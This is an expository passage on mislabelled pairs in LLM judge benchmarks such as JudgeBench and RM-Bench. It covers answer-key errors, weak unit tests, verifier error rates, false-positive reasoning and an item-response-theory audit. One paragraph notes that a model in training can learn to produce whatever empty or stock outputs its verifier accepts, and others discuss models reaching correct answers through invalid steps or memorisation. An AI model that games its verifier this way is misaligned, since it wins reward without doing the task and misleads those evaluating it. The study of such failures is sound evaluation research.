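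It isn't clear why the rejected response counts as incorrect. The chosen response ends with "the answer is: even", while the rejected one has the word in a sentence about "an even function". Answer extraction is a likely cause, since a strict comparison would accept "even" and reject "even function". Alternatively, the original response may have contained an error that the rewriting removed.

In item math/7081, both responses are wrong. The task is to write 0.72666…, in which only the 6 repeats, as a fraction. The standard method is to multiply by two powers of ten so that the repeating parts cancel:

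1. Let x = 0.72666…
2. Then 1000x = 726.666… and 100x = 72.666…
3. Subtracting gives 900x = 654, so x = 654/900 = 109/150.

The chosen response subtracts x from 1000x and writes 999x = 726, which gives 242/333. But the repeating parts don't line up, so the right-hand side should be 726.666… − 0.72666… = 725.94. The rejected response makes the same mistake with 100x, writing 99x = 72 instead of 99x = 71.94, and gets 8/11.

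| | Fraction | Decimal value |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 109/150 | 0.72667 |
| Chosen response | 242/333 | 0.72673 |
| Rejected response | 8/11 | 0.72727 |

Land and Bikel count the label as wrong because they think the rejected response makes fewer mistakes. It reads the decimal correctly at the start, whereas the chosen one first copies it as 0.726. The chosen answer is about ten times closer to the true value, but both answers are wrong, so the pair is ill-posed by the standard of correctness. The chosen answer would be right if all three digits repeated, as in 0.726726…, so the answer key may belong to a differently printed version of the question. The error could also have entered during the rewriting.

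### Tests that pass bad code and fail good code

Item code/599 is a request for a JavaScript function that counts even and odd palindromes separately from 1 to n. (A palindrome is a number such as 121 that reads the same backwards.) For n = 3, the palindromes are 1, 2 and 3, so the function should return [1, 2], for one even number and two odd ones.

The chosen program counts correctly but ends with `return (evenCount, oddCount);`. In JavaScript, the comma keeps only the last value, so the function returns only the odd count, 2, although the same expression would return both counts in Python. The rejected program returns a proper array.

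Land and Bikel attribute the buggy code among RM-Bench's chosen responses to unit tests that happen to miss the fault. Tests often miss faults that only unusual inputs reveal, but this function returns a single number instead of the expected two values for every n, so any test that compared its output with the expected one should have failed it. If the answer key is correct, a verifier also has to make two mistakes to swap the labels on a pair of responses, passing the bad one and failing the good one. Two unrelated mistakes are unlikely, so a single cause seems more plausible, such as a test script that ignores failed comparisons or an error in the rewriting.

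Tests can also give different verdicts on programs that do the same thing. In item code/843, the task is to write a Rust function that returns the length of a string, and both responses contain identical functions. They differ only in the explanation and in a short demonstration program that the rejected response adds. If the verifier ran the demonstration along with the function, its main function could have clashed with the one in the test program, since a Rust program can have only one.

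Item code/685 asks for a Go function that keeps the strings beginning with a given prefix. Both programs use the same loop, but the chosen one starts from an empty list and the rejected one from a nil list, which is declared but not initialized. The two lists behave alike in ordinary use, but some of Go's comparison tools treat them as different. The first example in the question has an empty input, so a test of that example written with such a tool would reject a program that users would consider correct.

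Pairs like these are fairly common in RM-Bench. Before fitting their statistical model, Land and Bikel set aside 137 items from all their benchmarks because the models' most common verdict on them was a tie or was invalid. Of these items, 66 were RM-Bench coding pairs and 54 were RM-Bench mathematics pairs.

Studies of the tests suggest that weak tests are the more common problem. HumanEvalPack is based on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, and models' measured success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had. They also found errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Zhang (2026) of MBPP, a similar collection, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended set rejected. On inspection, only about half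 of those programs were wrong, so the extended tests had also rejected correct code.

Using a language model to write better tests doesn't solve the problem either. When Rajan (2026) tried this on software repair tasks, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

### Strict rules and lenient models

Rule-based answer checks err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checks tested by Huang and colleagues (2026) accepted a mathematics answer, the answer was correct at least 99% of the time. But on average the checks accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers, and on general science questions only 35% to 58%.

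Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these differed from the answer key only in language, formatting or notation. The percentage also depends on how many wrong answers there were to reject, so it is not an error rate in the usual sense. If a model answers nearly everything correctly, many of even a good verifier's rejections will be correct responses.

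A language model can recognise an answer in an unfamiliar form, but it is also more likely than a rule-based verifier to accept a wrong one. Cai and colleagues (2026) tested both on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The language model rejected 16.2% of the correct responses, compared with 10.4% for the rule-based verifier, and accepted 33.6% of the incorrect ones, while the rule-based verifier accepted none.

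At these rates, if the language model checked 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses, it would accept 838 of the correct ones and 336 of the incorrect ones. So 29% of the 1,174 accepted responses would be wrong, and any of them could become a chosen response in a judge benchmark. Of the 826 responses it would reject, 162 (20%) would be correct. The table compares these results with those of the rule-based verifier and of JudgeBench's approach, which uses both and drops responses on which they disagree. It assumes that the answer key is correct, that errors are independent, and that each pair combines a random accepted response with a random rejected one.

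| Verifier | Chosen responses that are wrong | Rejected responses that are right | Pairs with both labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0% | 9% | 91% |
| Language model | 29% | 20% | 57% |
| Both, disagreements dropped | 0% | 2% | 98% |

The last row shows why Tan and colleagues' second check was worth adding, but the row is optimistic because two verifiers can fail on the same odd response, as they seem to have done in math.53. Cai and colleagues' rates also come from free-form mathematics answers, which are harder to check than a multiple-choice letter.

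When the answer key is correct, a single verifier error usually makes a pair invalid, because both responses are right or both are wrong. Strict matching rules tend to cause the first problem by rejecting right answers, while lenient model graders tend to cause the second by accepting wrong ones.

Not every verifier fits this pattern. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Unit tests are rule-based but often accept bad code. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

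Some model-based verifiers accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers with single punctuation marks and stock openings such as "Thought process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. These errors matter most in training, where a model can learn to produce whatever its verifier accepts. They are less likely to affect the labels in JudgeBench and RM-Bench, because the responses there are mostly ordinary attempts at a question.

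Difficulty is more relevant to judge benchmarks because their builders look for hard questions. Yan and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose language models lose about 20 points of accuracy when verifying answers to hard items, even with a reference answer. The best systems they tested lost about 8 points.

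## Correct final answers reached through invalid steps

Even when the answer key is right and the verifier parses the response properly, a response with faulty reasoning can be labelled "correct". One RM-Bench problem asks for 1 + 2/(3 + 4/5) as a single fraction. The sum in brackets is 19/5, 2 divided by 19/5 is 10/19, and adding 1 gives 29/19. In four variants of the problem's response pair, the chosen response first miscopies the expression as 1 + 2/3 + 4/5, which equals 37/15. It then continues as if the brackets were still there and reaches 29/19.

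Every generative model that Land and Bikel tested disagreed with the label on all four variants. They count the label as wrong because the rejected response copies the expression correctly, but they don't say what answer it reaches. If that answer was wrong, 108 models all failed to pick the right answer to a short sum. It seems more likely that the rejected response also reached 29/19 and the verifier failed to recognize it. GPT-4o rewrote RM-Bench's responses in several styles, so it may have dropped the missing brackets from a sound solution. A typeset fraction's layout shows what belongs under the line, but the same fraction written on one line of plain text needs brackets to show it.

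Another RM-Bench problem concerns a circle with diameter AB = 24. As a point C moves around the circle, the centroid of triangle ABC traces a closed curve, and the task is to find the area inside it. The centroid is the average of the three corners, so if the centre of the circle is the origin, A and B cancel and the centroid is at C/3. It therefore traces a circle of radius 12/3 = 4, with an area of 16π, or about 50. Both responses reach 50. The rejected response derives it from coordinates as above. The chosen response gives the centroid's horizontal position as A + B + C/3 instead of (A + B + C)/3, makes the same mistake for the vertical position, and then appeals to symmetry for the radius.

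The malformed formula could misplace the curve, but it can't change the curve's size, because A and B never move and C is still divided by three. The question asks only for the area, so the error doesn't affect the answer. The verifier must have failed here as well, because it marked one of two correct answers as incorrect.

In both problems the faulty line does little damage to the argument. Other false positives have hardly any argument behind the answer.

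### How invalid steps lead to correct answers

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted false positives by how the solution reached the correct answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward only for correct final answers, then had it attempt 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of error types, and four human annotators checked the solutions and revised the list. The final list has six types. Most of the examples below come from their paper.

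| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation: inferring a rule from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance: an error that does not affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |
| Neglected preconditions: using an operation without checking that it is allowed | Looks for the largest solution of x² = 2x and divides by x, which gives 2 but loses the solution 0 | 34 |
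| Unverified assumptions: assuming a special case that happens to be the right one | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence: an invalid method that gives the right number | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle steps: the right answer appears without a derivation | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes x = 73 | 21 |

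The types differ in how much of the solution is worth keeping. In one question, a point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up by 2, then reflected in the y-axis. After six rounds of this the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. Each round takes (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), so two rounds return any point to its starting position. Six rounds do too, so the answer is (−7, −1).

The model treated each movement as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was right only because two and six are both even. A second version of the model, trained with a reward for sound reasoning, found the two-round cycle and reasoned correctly from it, but in an unnecessary final check it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Both solutions count as false positives, although the first is based on a misunderstanding of the question and the second answers it properly.

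Stronger models often make the first error in the table. One question asks for the last digit of the sum of the 2023rd row in a triangle of numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 listed cases, found that a key quantity has the same value for rows 1 and 21, and claimed without proof that it repeats. The claim is true, since the sum of row n is 2ⁿ − n, whose last digit repeats every 20 rows. But one match is weak evidence. The sums of rows 2 and 4, for example, are 2 and 12, which end in the same digit, but the last digit does not repeat every two rows.

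An unproved assumption can be easy to repair. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a Qwen model's solution to a problem that asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when the quadratic f(x) = ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The model assumed that f(0) = 1, f(½) = −1 and f(1) = 1, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17. It checked that this quadratic stays within the limits and concluded that 17 is the maximum.

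The check shows that 17 is possible, but not that nothing larger is. The missing part is short:

1. Writing out f(0), f(½) and f(1) and solving for the coefficients gives a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(½), b = 4f(½) − 3f(0) − f(1) and c = f(0).
2. Each of the three values of f lies between −1 and 1, so |a| is at most 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, |b| is at most 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and |c| is at most 1.
3. The total is therefore at most 17.

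Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct answer, 245, to an AIME competition problem involving sums over pairs of subsets. Its response lists seven steps, such as deriving a formula, simplifying it and calculating a ratio, but carries out none of them before stating the answer, so there is no reasoning to correct.

### How common false positives are

Researchers have counted false positives by hand since at least 2022. That year, an estimated 8% of the correct answers that Minerva, a mathematics model from Google, gave on MATH were false positives. The rate was below 5% at the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 30% at the hardest, though these figures came from only 20 questions per level.

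Wang and colleagues looked for the same fault in six open models, three general Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics. The questions came from MATH, AIME and the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH. A program compared the final answers with the key, and people then read the solutions it had accepted. They found false positives with every model, benchmark and sampling method they tried. The rate rose with the difficulty of the benchmark, and general models had higher rates on AIME than specialised ones. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower rate than Llama 3.1 70B, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

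Mang and colleagues had people check 859 correct answers from the two versions of their small model. These people found an invalid step in 38% of the correct answers by the version trained on final answers, and in 33% of those by the version trained on reasoning. The results for each benchmark, with both versions combined, were:

| Benchmark | Correct answers checked | Share with an invalid step |
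|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 14% |
| AIME | 71 | 41% |
| AMC | 236 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% |

Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to detect false positives in their larger experiments. It missed only 9 of the 304 that people had found. But their table also shows that Gemini flagged 388 solutions, and people judged 93 of those, almost a quarter, to be sound. This seems inconsistent with their claim that it makes "very few spurious accusations". False-positive rates based on Gemini alone are therefore probably too high.

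Larger models also produce false positives. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which the small model had reached the correct answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never by valid reasoning. They gave each question once to four leading models of 2025 and had people read the responses. GPT-5 had an invalid step in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The questions were chosen because they had produced false positives in the small model, so the rates on ordinary questions should be lower. The figure for o4-mini is hard to interpret because the model wrote so little that the annotators couldn't always tell whether a step was wrong or just missing.

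In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempt 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. The models reached the correct answer in 154 of the 237 solutions. Of these 154, 24 (16%) contained a false step, but only 2 of those 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer.

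Even experts find it hard to agree on such errors. Physicists labelled about three quarters of the solutions, and two language models labelled all of them by debating each other. The physicists and the models agreed on 79% of the solutions they both labelled about whether there was an error. The lead author settled the disagreements, and those decisions determined the labels of 16 of the 24 false positives.

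These rates are not directly comparable because the studies define errors differently. Yeadon and colleagues count the first false statement, however minor, but do not count a plausible claim merely because its proof is missing. Under that rule, the proof that 17 is possible might pass as sound, although Wang and colleagues present it as a logical error. Wang and colleagues allowed their annotators to ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. Yet one of their examples is a solution that puts ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 at 3.318 instead of 3.847, which does not change the answer because the question needs only the whole-number part, 3. Counting every slip and gap will give a much higher rate than counting only answers with no real argument behind them.

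### Why the rate depends on the question and the sampling

The simplest way to get a correct answer without valid reasoning is to guess. Suppose a model solves a question soundly with probability s. Otherwise it guesses, and is right with probability g. A correct answer then comes from sound reasoning with probability s and from a guess with probability (1 − s)g, so the share of false positives among correct answers is

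(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

The table gives this share for four answer formats and three levels of difficulty.

| Answer format | Chance that a guess is right | Model solves 90% | Model solves 50% | Model solves 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 in 2 | 5% | 33% | 67% |
| Five options | 1 in 5 | 2% | 17% | 44% |
| Ten options | 1 in 10 | 1% | 9% | 29% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

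Difficulty matters as much as format because lucky guesses make up a larger share of a model's correct answers on questions it rarely solves. A model's guesses are also better than random. If it can rule out six of ten options, it has a one in four chance of picking the correct answer from the rest. Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions for this reason.

JudgeBench's filter makes the problem worse by removing the questions that GPT-4o always got right. This also removes many sound solutions, so the remaining questions are closer to the right-hand side of the table.

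But guessing cannot explain every false positive. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing should produce almost none, as the last row of the table shows. Yet people found an invalid step in 41% of the correct AIME answers by Mang and colleagues' models.

Invalid steps can lead to a correct final answer partly because many questions ask for less than the solution contains. The solution to an AIME problem is often a fraction m/n, but the problem asks for m + n so that the answer is a whole number. In one case Mang and colleagues describe, the correct probability was 7/22 and the model derived 9/20, which both give 29. Absolute values, last digits, remainders and rounding also turn many different results into the same answer, which can hide an error in the derivation.

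Another possible reason is that the model has memorised the answer. Mang and colleagues made their model state a final answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced miracle steps and 63% for problems with other types of false positive. This would make sense if the model had seen the problems in training and gave the memorised answer when its derivation failed. The evidence is indirect, though, because with 64 tries a model that could only predict what kind of number to expect could also do fairly well.

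Drawing more responses per question doesn't change the share of false positives among all correct responses, but it makes a lucky correct response more likely on questions the model cannot solve. If each guess has a chance g of being right, the chance of at least one correct guess in k attempts is 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ. With ten options, this rises from 10% for one attempt to 41% for five. With a thousand possible answers, it is only 0.5% after five attempts but reaches 23% after 256.

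Such luck particularly affects pass@N, the often-reported share of problems with at least one correct answer in N attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, the version of Mang and colleagues' model trained on final answers reached a correct answer on about 58% of the problems, but Gemini accepted at least one solution as sound on only 26.7%. Gemini rejects some sound solutions, but if the model can really solve a problem, Gemini should accept at least one of that many attempts. Wang and colleagues also found many more false positives with pass@N than when a reward model selected the best of the N responses.

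Building a judge benchmark resembles pass@N in one way, since one correct final answer among several responses is enough. If only one of GPT-4o's five responses to a JudgeBench question is correct, it becomes the chosen response regardless of how it reached its answer.

### Does a false positive invalidate the label?

A false positive among the chosen responses doesn't necessarily make the label wrong, because the rejected response has faults too. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) sorts responses into four groups by whether the reasoning and the answer are each right. Outcome labels ignore the reasoning, so it seems they could rank a response with bad reasoning above one with good reasoning.

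If the question and the key are sound, however, a response with a wrong answer must contain an invalid step or state an answer that doesn't follow from its own steps. If the test is whether the whole solution is valid, the rejected response can therefore at best tie with the chosen one. They tie when the chosen response is a false positive, since both are then flawed, and the correct answer is a natural way to break the tie.

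In practice, the rejected response also tends to have worse reasoning. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of language models look for defects in solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME. The panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects in solutions with a correct answer, 0.17 of them fatal to the argument, and 4.86 in solutions with a wrong answer, 2.31 of them fatal. No people were involved in flagging these defects, and a model that can tell an answer is wrong may search harder for errors. Still, a gap this large suggests that in most pairs the response with the right answer also has the better argument.

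The case against relying on the label is that reasoning can be more or less sound. A rejected response may reason correctly until a slip in its last line, while the chosen response guessed the correct answer. Both contain an invalid step, but most teachers would give the rejected one more marks. Two responses that both fail a pass-or-fail test of reasoning may therefore still differ greatly in quality.

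How many pairs this affects depends largely on the model that wrote the responses. In the physics solutions, 2 of the 154 correct answers, or just over 1%, lacked a valid supporting argument. For the version of Qwen3-4B trained on final answers, 43 of the 131 false positives in the first table are miracle steps or numerical coincidences. That is roughly one in nine of the 403 correct answers that people checked from this version. GPT-4o was stronger than Qwen3-4B, but it was given questions on which its answers were uncertain and was allowed to guess, so the share in JudgeBench could well be above 1%.

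Even then, the label is in doubt only if the rejected response is mostly sound. Suppose a tenth of JudgeBench's 350 chosen responses were guesses, and a third of those were paired with a response that made only a late slip. About 12 pairs would have a debatable label. Both fractions are invented, but they show how the first argument can be right about most pairs and still leave some labels in doubt.

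### A pair on which two kinds of judge disagree

In a made-up question, a club has five women and four men. How many different committees of three include at least one man? The options are (A) 64, (B) 74, (C) 80 and (D) 84.

The first response runs:

- Step 1: Pick one of the 4 men, then any 2 of the other 8 people. That gives 4 × 28 = 112 committees.
- Step 2: 112 is not an option, so the best guess is B, 74.

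The second response runs:

- Step 1: There are 84 ways to pick 3 people out of 9.
- Step 2: 10 of these committees contain only women.
- Step 3: That leaves 84 − 10 = 64, so the answer is A.

The correct answer is 74. The first response counts every committee with two men twice and every committee with three men three times, then abandons its result and guesses 74. The second uses the right method but gets the final subtraction wrong. Because the labels depend only on the final answer, the first response is marked as chosen and the second as rejected.

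A judge that checks only answers works out that the result is 74, picks the first response and gets the point without needing to read either derivation. A judge that checks steps will find that the first response fails at its first step and the second only at its last. If it prefers the response with sounder reasoning, it picks the second and gets no point. If it requires every step to be valid, it declares a tie whichever response is shown first, which also earns no point under JudgeBench's scoring rule.

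The two kinds of judge apply different meanings of "better", and which meaning is right depends on what the judge is for. The first response is better for someone who needs the number of committees and won't read the working, and for a system that generates many answers and has to submit one. For these uses the outcome label is right, and a judge that prefers the second response makes a serious mistake.

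The second response is more useful to someone who wants to learn the method or will check the working, because correcting one digit makes it a complete solution, while the first has no method worth correcting. The second is also better evidence that its author could solve the same problem for a larger club.

The difference matters most in training, where a model learns to produce more of whatever the judge prefers. Mang and colleagues tested this by training the second version of their model with a reward model that scored the whole solution from 0 to 10 against a checklist for each problem. Its solutions contained 50 miracle steps by Gemini's count, compared with 175 for the version trained on final answers. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions having more room for mistakes. The second version also reached more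 correct final answers.

Neither response is clearly better by JudgeBench's own standard of factual and logical correctness, because the first is factually correct in its last line and the second is logically correct until its last line.

A judge's score on such pairs doesn't show whether it can check reasoning, and asking it to check steps does not guarantee that it will. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to find errors in the physics solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. Accuracy, averaged over solutions with and without errors, rose from 64% to 80%. But the models got better at finding errors only in solutions with a wrong answer, where the share they caught rose by 30 percentage points. When the answer was correct but a step was wrong, knowing the answer didn't help, and the models may have caught slightly fewer errors.

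Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the models false information about the correct answer. When they presented a solution's wrong answer as correct, the models flagged an error 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. When the false information made an error-free solution look wrong, the models flagged it 58 points more often. In 83% of these additional flags, they identified a step in the derivation as wrong, although every step was sound.

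## A statistical audit of labels across seven benchmarks

Land and Bikel found many of the faulty pairs in JudgeBench and RM-Bench by looking for labels that strong models reject more often than weak models do. They had 114 models answer 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test judges: JudgeBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The other three are sets of four-option questions: GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K.

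The panel consisted of 108 generative models and six reward models, released between 2023 and 2026. The smallest had 0.8 billion parameters, and the strongest were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method needs this spread because it compares weak models with strong ones.

### The four-parameter curve

The audit uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse human exams. The method estimates each person's ability and the properties of each question, such as its difficulty, from a record of who answered which questions correctly. The audit applies it to models instead of people, and counts a model's answer as correct if it matches the benchmark's label, even if that label is wrong.

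For each item, the probability P that a model agrees with the label is

P = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability, on a scale where the panel's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
- b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steep the curve is around that point.
- c is the probability that a very weak model agrees with the label. For a pair this is often about one half, because a weak model guesses.
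- d is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model agrees with the label.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

A model of average ability agrees with the label 75% of the time on a sound pair with c = 0.5, d = 1, a = 2 and b = 0. A model one standard deviation above average agrees 94% of the time.

In human testing, d allows for careless mistakes by able people, so it is usually close to 1. Land and Bikel use it to look for bad labels. If d is close to 0, even the strongest model would almost never agree with the label, possibly because the label is wrong.

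### From responses to flags

The audit has four steps:

1. Remove the items that can't show a trend. On 137 items the generative models' most common verdict was a tie or invalid, and on 1,685 every generative model gave the same answer. This leaves 19,164 items.
2. Estimate each model's ability from 16,300 of the remaining items. These are the ones where the models that agreed with the label also tended to do well on the rest of that part of the benchmark.
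3. Keep the abilities fixed and fit a curve to each of the 19,164 items twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. Each time, choose a, b and c to make the observed responses as likely as possible.
4. Compare the two fits. The score is Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1), where ℓ is the logarithm of the likelihood, averaged over the models.

The curve can only rise with ability when d = 1 and can only fall when d = 0. A positive Δℓ therefore means that stronger models agree with the label less, so the audit flags the item.

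The second step leaves out items that run against the general trend. Ability here means agreement with the labels, so if many labels were wrong, the models that agreed with them would look strong. The second step reduces this risk, though the method doesn't depend heavily on it. Without this step, precision among the 200 most suspicious items (the share that the audit's own check found to be mislabelled) fell from 95% to 92%.

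Land and Bikel tried estimating d directly and flagging the items where it was low, but the estimates clustered at the two ends of the range. For 12,357 items d was above 0.999, so d could not be used to rank them. The fitting procedure also sometimes settled on the wrong curve. For one mislabelled item in RewardBench 2, it gave d = 0.73, although a falling curve fitted the responses better.

### A small example

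Suppose six models judge two pairs. The abilities and responses are invented.

| Model | Ability θ | Agrees with the label on pair 1 | Agrees with the label on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | No | Yes |
| B | −1.0 | Yes | No |
| C | −0.5 | Yes | No |
| D | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| E | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| F | 1.5 | No | Yes |

On pair 1, the three weaker models agree with the label two times out of three, and the three stronger ones never do.

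With d = 0, the best curve stays at 2/3 for A, B and C, then drops almost to 0 for D, E and F. Under this curve, A disagrees with probability 1/3, B and C each agree with probability 2/3, and D, E and F almost certainly disagree. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148. Its logarithm is −1.91, or −0.318 per model.

With d = 1, the curve can't fall, so it fits best when it is almost flat at 1/3, the overall rate of agreement. The two agreements then have a probability of 1/3 each and the four disagreements 2/3 each. The product is 16/729, or about 0.022, and its logarithm is −0.637 per model.

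So Δℓ = −0.318 − (−0.637), or about 0.32, and the audit would flag the pair. Pair 2 has the same responses with "yes" and "no" swapped. Its Δℓ is about −0.32, and the pair looks like an ordinary hard question that only stronger models can answer.

Δℓ is averaged over the panel's 114 models, so a small value can represent a lot of evidence. A Δℓ of 0.05 means that the falling curve makes the whole set of responses about 300 times as likely as the rising curve does. The hawk question, whose key is wrong, has a Δℓ of 0.252.

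### How accurate the flags are

The audit flagged 874 items, or 5% of those with a fitted curve. Checking about 20,000 labels by hand would have been impractical, so Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 classify each item as correctly labelled, mislabelled or subjective (both responses are acceptable). They made an exception for GPQA Diamond and assumed that all its labels were correct, because experts wrote the questions and non-experts can't reliably check them.

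By this standard, 95% of the 200 items with the highest Δℓ were mislabelled, not counting subjective items. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

That 3% amounts to roughly 550 faulty labels among the more than 18,000 items the audit didn't flag, compared with about 710 among those it did. If GPT-5.4's classifications are right, the method finds a little over half of the bad labels.

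Ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagree with the label is much simpler than fitting curves and works almost as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. Counting all the models instead gives only 73.5%, so most of the useful information is in the strongest models' answers. The fitted curves add a few percentage points and avoid an arbitrary choice of how many top models to count.

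### Flagged pairs in each benchmark

The table covers the parts of the judge benchmarks whose labels come from checked answers or tests. Percentages are shares of the items with a fitted curve. The last column counts items with Δℓ above 0.05, all of which Land and Bikel reviewed by hand.

| Part | Items in the audit | Items with a fitted curve | Flagged | Reviewed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 102 | 97 | 14 (14%) | 6 |
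| JudgeBench, reasoning | 66 | 66 | 3 (5%) | 3 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 44 | 41 | 3 (7%) | 2 |
| JudgeBench, coding | 37 | 37 | 1 (3%) | 1 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 4,217 | 3,974 | 76 (2%) | 56 |
| RM-Bench, code | 1,830 | 1,729 | 196 (11%) | 114 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 149 | 147 | 13 (9%) | 7 |

The JudgeBench percentages are based on very few pairs. If we treat the 97 knowledge pairs as a random sample, the 14 flags among them are compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 23%. The one flag among 37 coding pairs is compatible with a true rate from near zero to 14%, so the audit doesn't establish that the coding labels are cleaner.

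RM-Bench's totals are large, but they count each original pair nine times, so one bad label can produce up to nine flags. The rates also vary little with style, at 1–3% in mathematics and 10–12% in code. The gap between the two subjects is more informative, and it fits the earlier evidence that unit tests often pass bad code or fail good code. RM-Bench accounts for 596 of the 874 flags, so the 81% figure mostly describes RM-Bench and may not hold for JudgeBench.

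The 9% for RewardBench 2 mathematics is surprisingly high for a set whose builders checked every item by hand, but it includes some false alarms. Each item has one chosen and three rejected responses, and strong models can prefer a rejected response that is nearly identical to the chosen one or explains more, even when the label is correct. Other flagged items had real errors in the chosen response, which the manual check missed.

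The flags also leave out some of the clearest problems. Three JudgeBench mathematics pairs have no curve because the models' most common verdict on them was a tie. Adding them to the three flagged pairs gives 6 suspect pairs out of 44, or 14%. The first step also removed 27 items across the benchmarks on which all the generative models rejected the label, because these items show no trend.

### The missing JudgeBench pairs

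The JudgeBench rows in the table add up to 249 pairs, but the benchmark has 350. The filters in the first step don't explain the difference, because they removed only 8 of the 249. Land and Bikel don't say what happened to the other 101.

The JudgeBench pairs in the audit were probably numbered before some were dropped. The audit has only 66 reasoning pairs and 44 mathematics pairs, yet it includes reasoning item 83 and mathematics item 53. Those numbers fit the full benchmark, which has 98 reasoning pairs and 56 mathematics pairs. The audit's GPQA Diamond set is also smaller than the published one, with 165 questions instead of 198.

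About a third of the knowledge and reasoning pairs are missing, compared with a fifth of the mathematics pairs and an eighth of the coding pairs. If pairs were dropped for reasons related to their quality, such as unusable answers from some models, the flagged rates for the remaining pairs would not apply to the whole benchmark. It would be wrong to multiply 14% by all 154 knowledge pairs and conclude that JudgeBench has 22 bad knowledge labels.

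### What the manual review found

A flag marks an item as suspicious, but a person still has to decide whether the label is wrong. By Land and Bikel's counts, 522 items outside GPQA Diamond had a Δℓ above 0.05 and received a manual review. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, only about half of the 20 reviewed items were mislabelled.

In JudgeBench, 12 of the 21 flagged pairs were above the threshold, and Land and Bikel describe eight of them. None of the eight clearly has a flipped label, meaning that the rejected response is correct and the chosen one is wrong. In the hawk question, both answers are wrong. In three others, both responses reach the same correct answer. In the other four, the correct answer depends on a convention, an unstated source, a point on which textbooks disagree, or the software on the test machine. Most of these pairs are ill-posed as tests of correctness because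 they should not require a preference between the two responses.

GPT-5.4 could classify an item as mislabelled, correctly labelled, subjective or uncertain, but it had no category for items with two wrong responses. The hawk question therefore counts as mislabelled, although swapping its labels wouldn't fix it.

The size of Δℓ doesn't show how serious an error is either. The highest value among the eight, 0.315, belongs to a puzzle about cutting up a square and a triangle, where both responses reach the correct answer of six pieces by muddled reasoning. The puzzle's answer key is correct, and its Δℓ is higher than the hawk question's only because strong models preferred the rejected response more consistently.

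This may be partly because the models in the audit were prompted to weigh instruction following, helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness, while JudgeBench's labels depend on correctness. A model that follows the prompt may choose a better-explained response even when the label is defensible under JudgeBench's rule.

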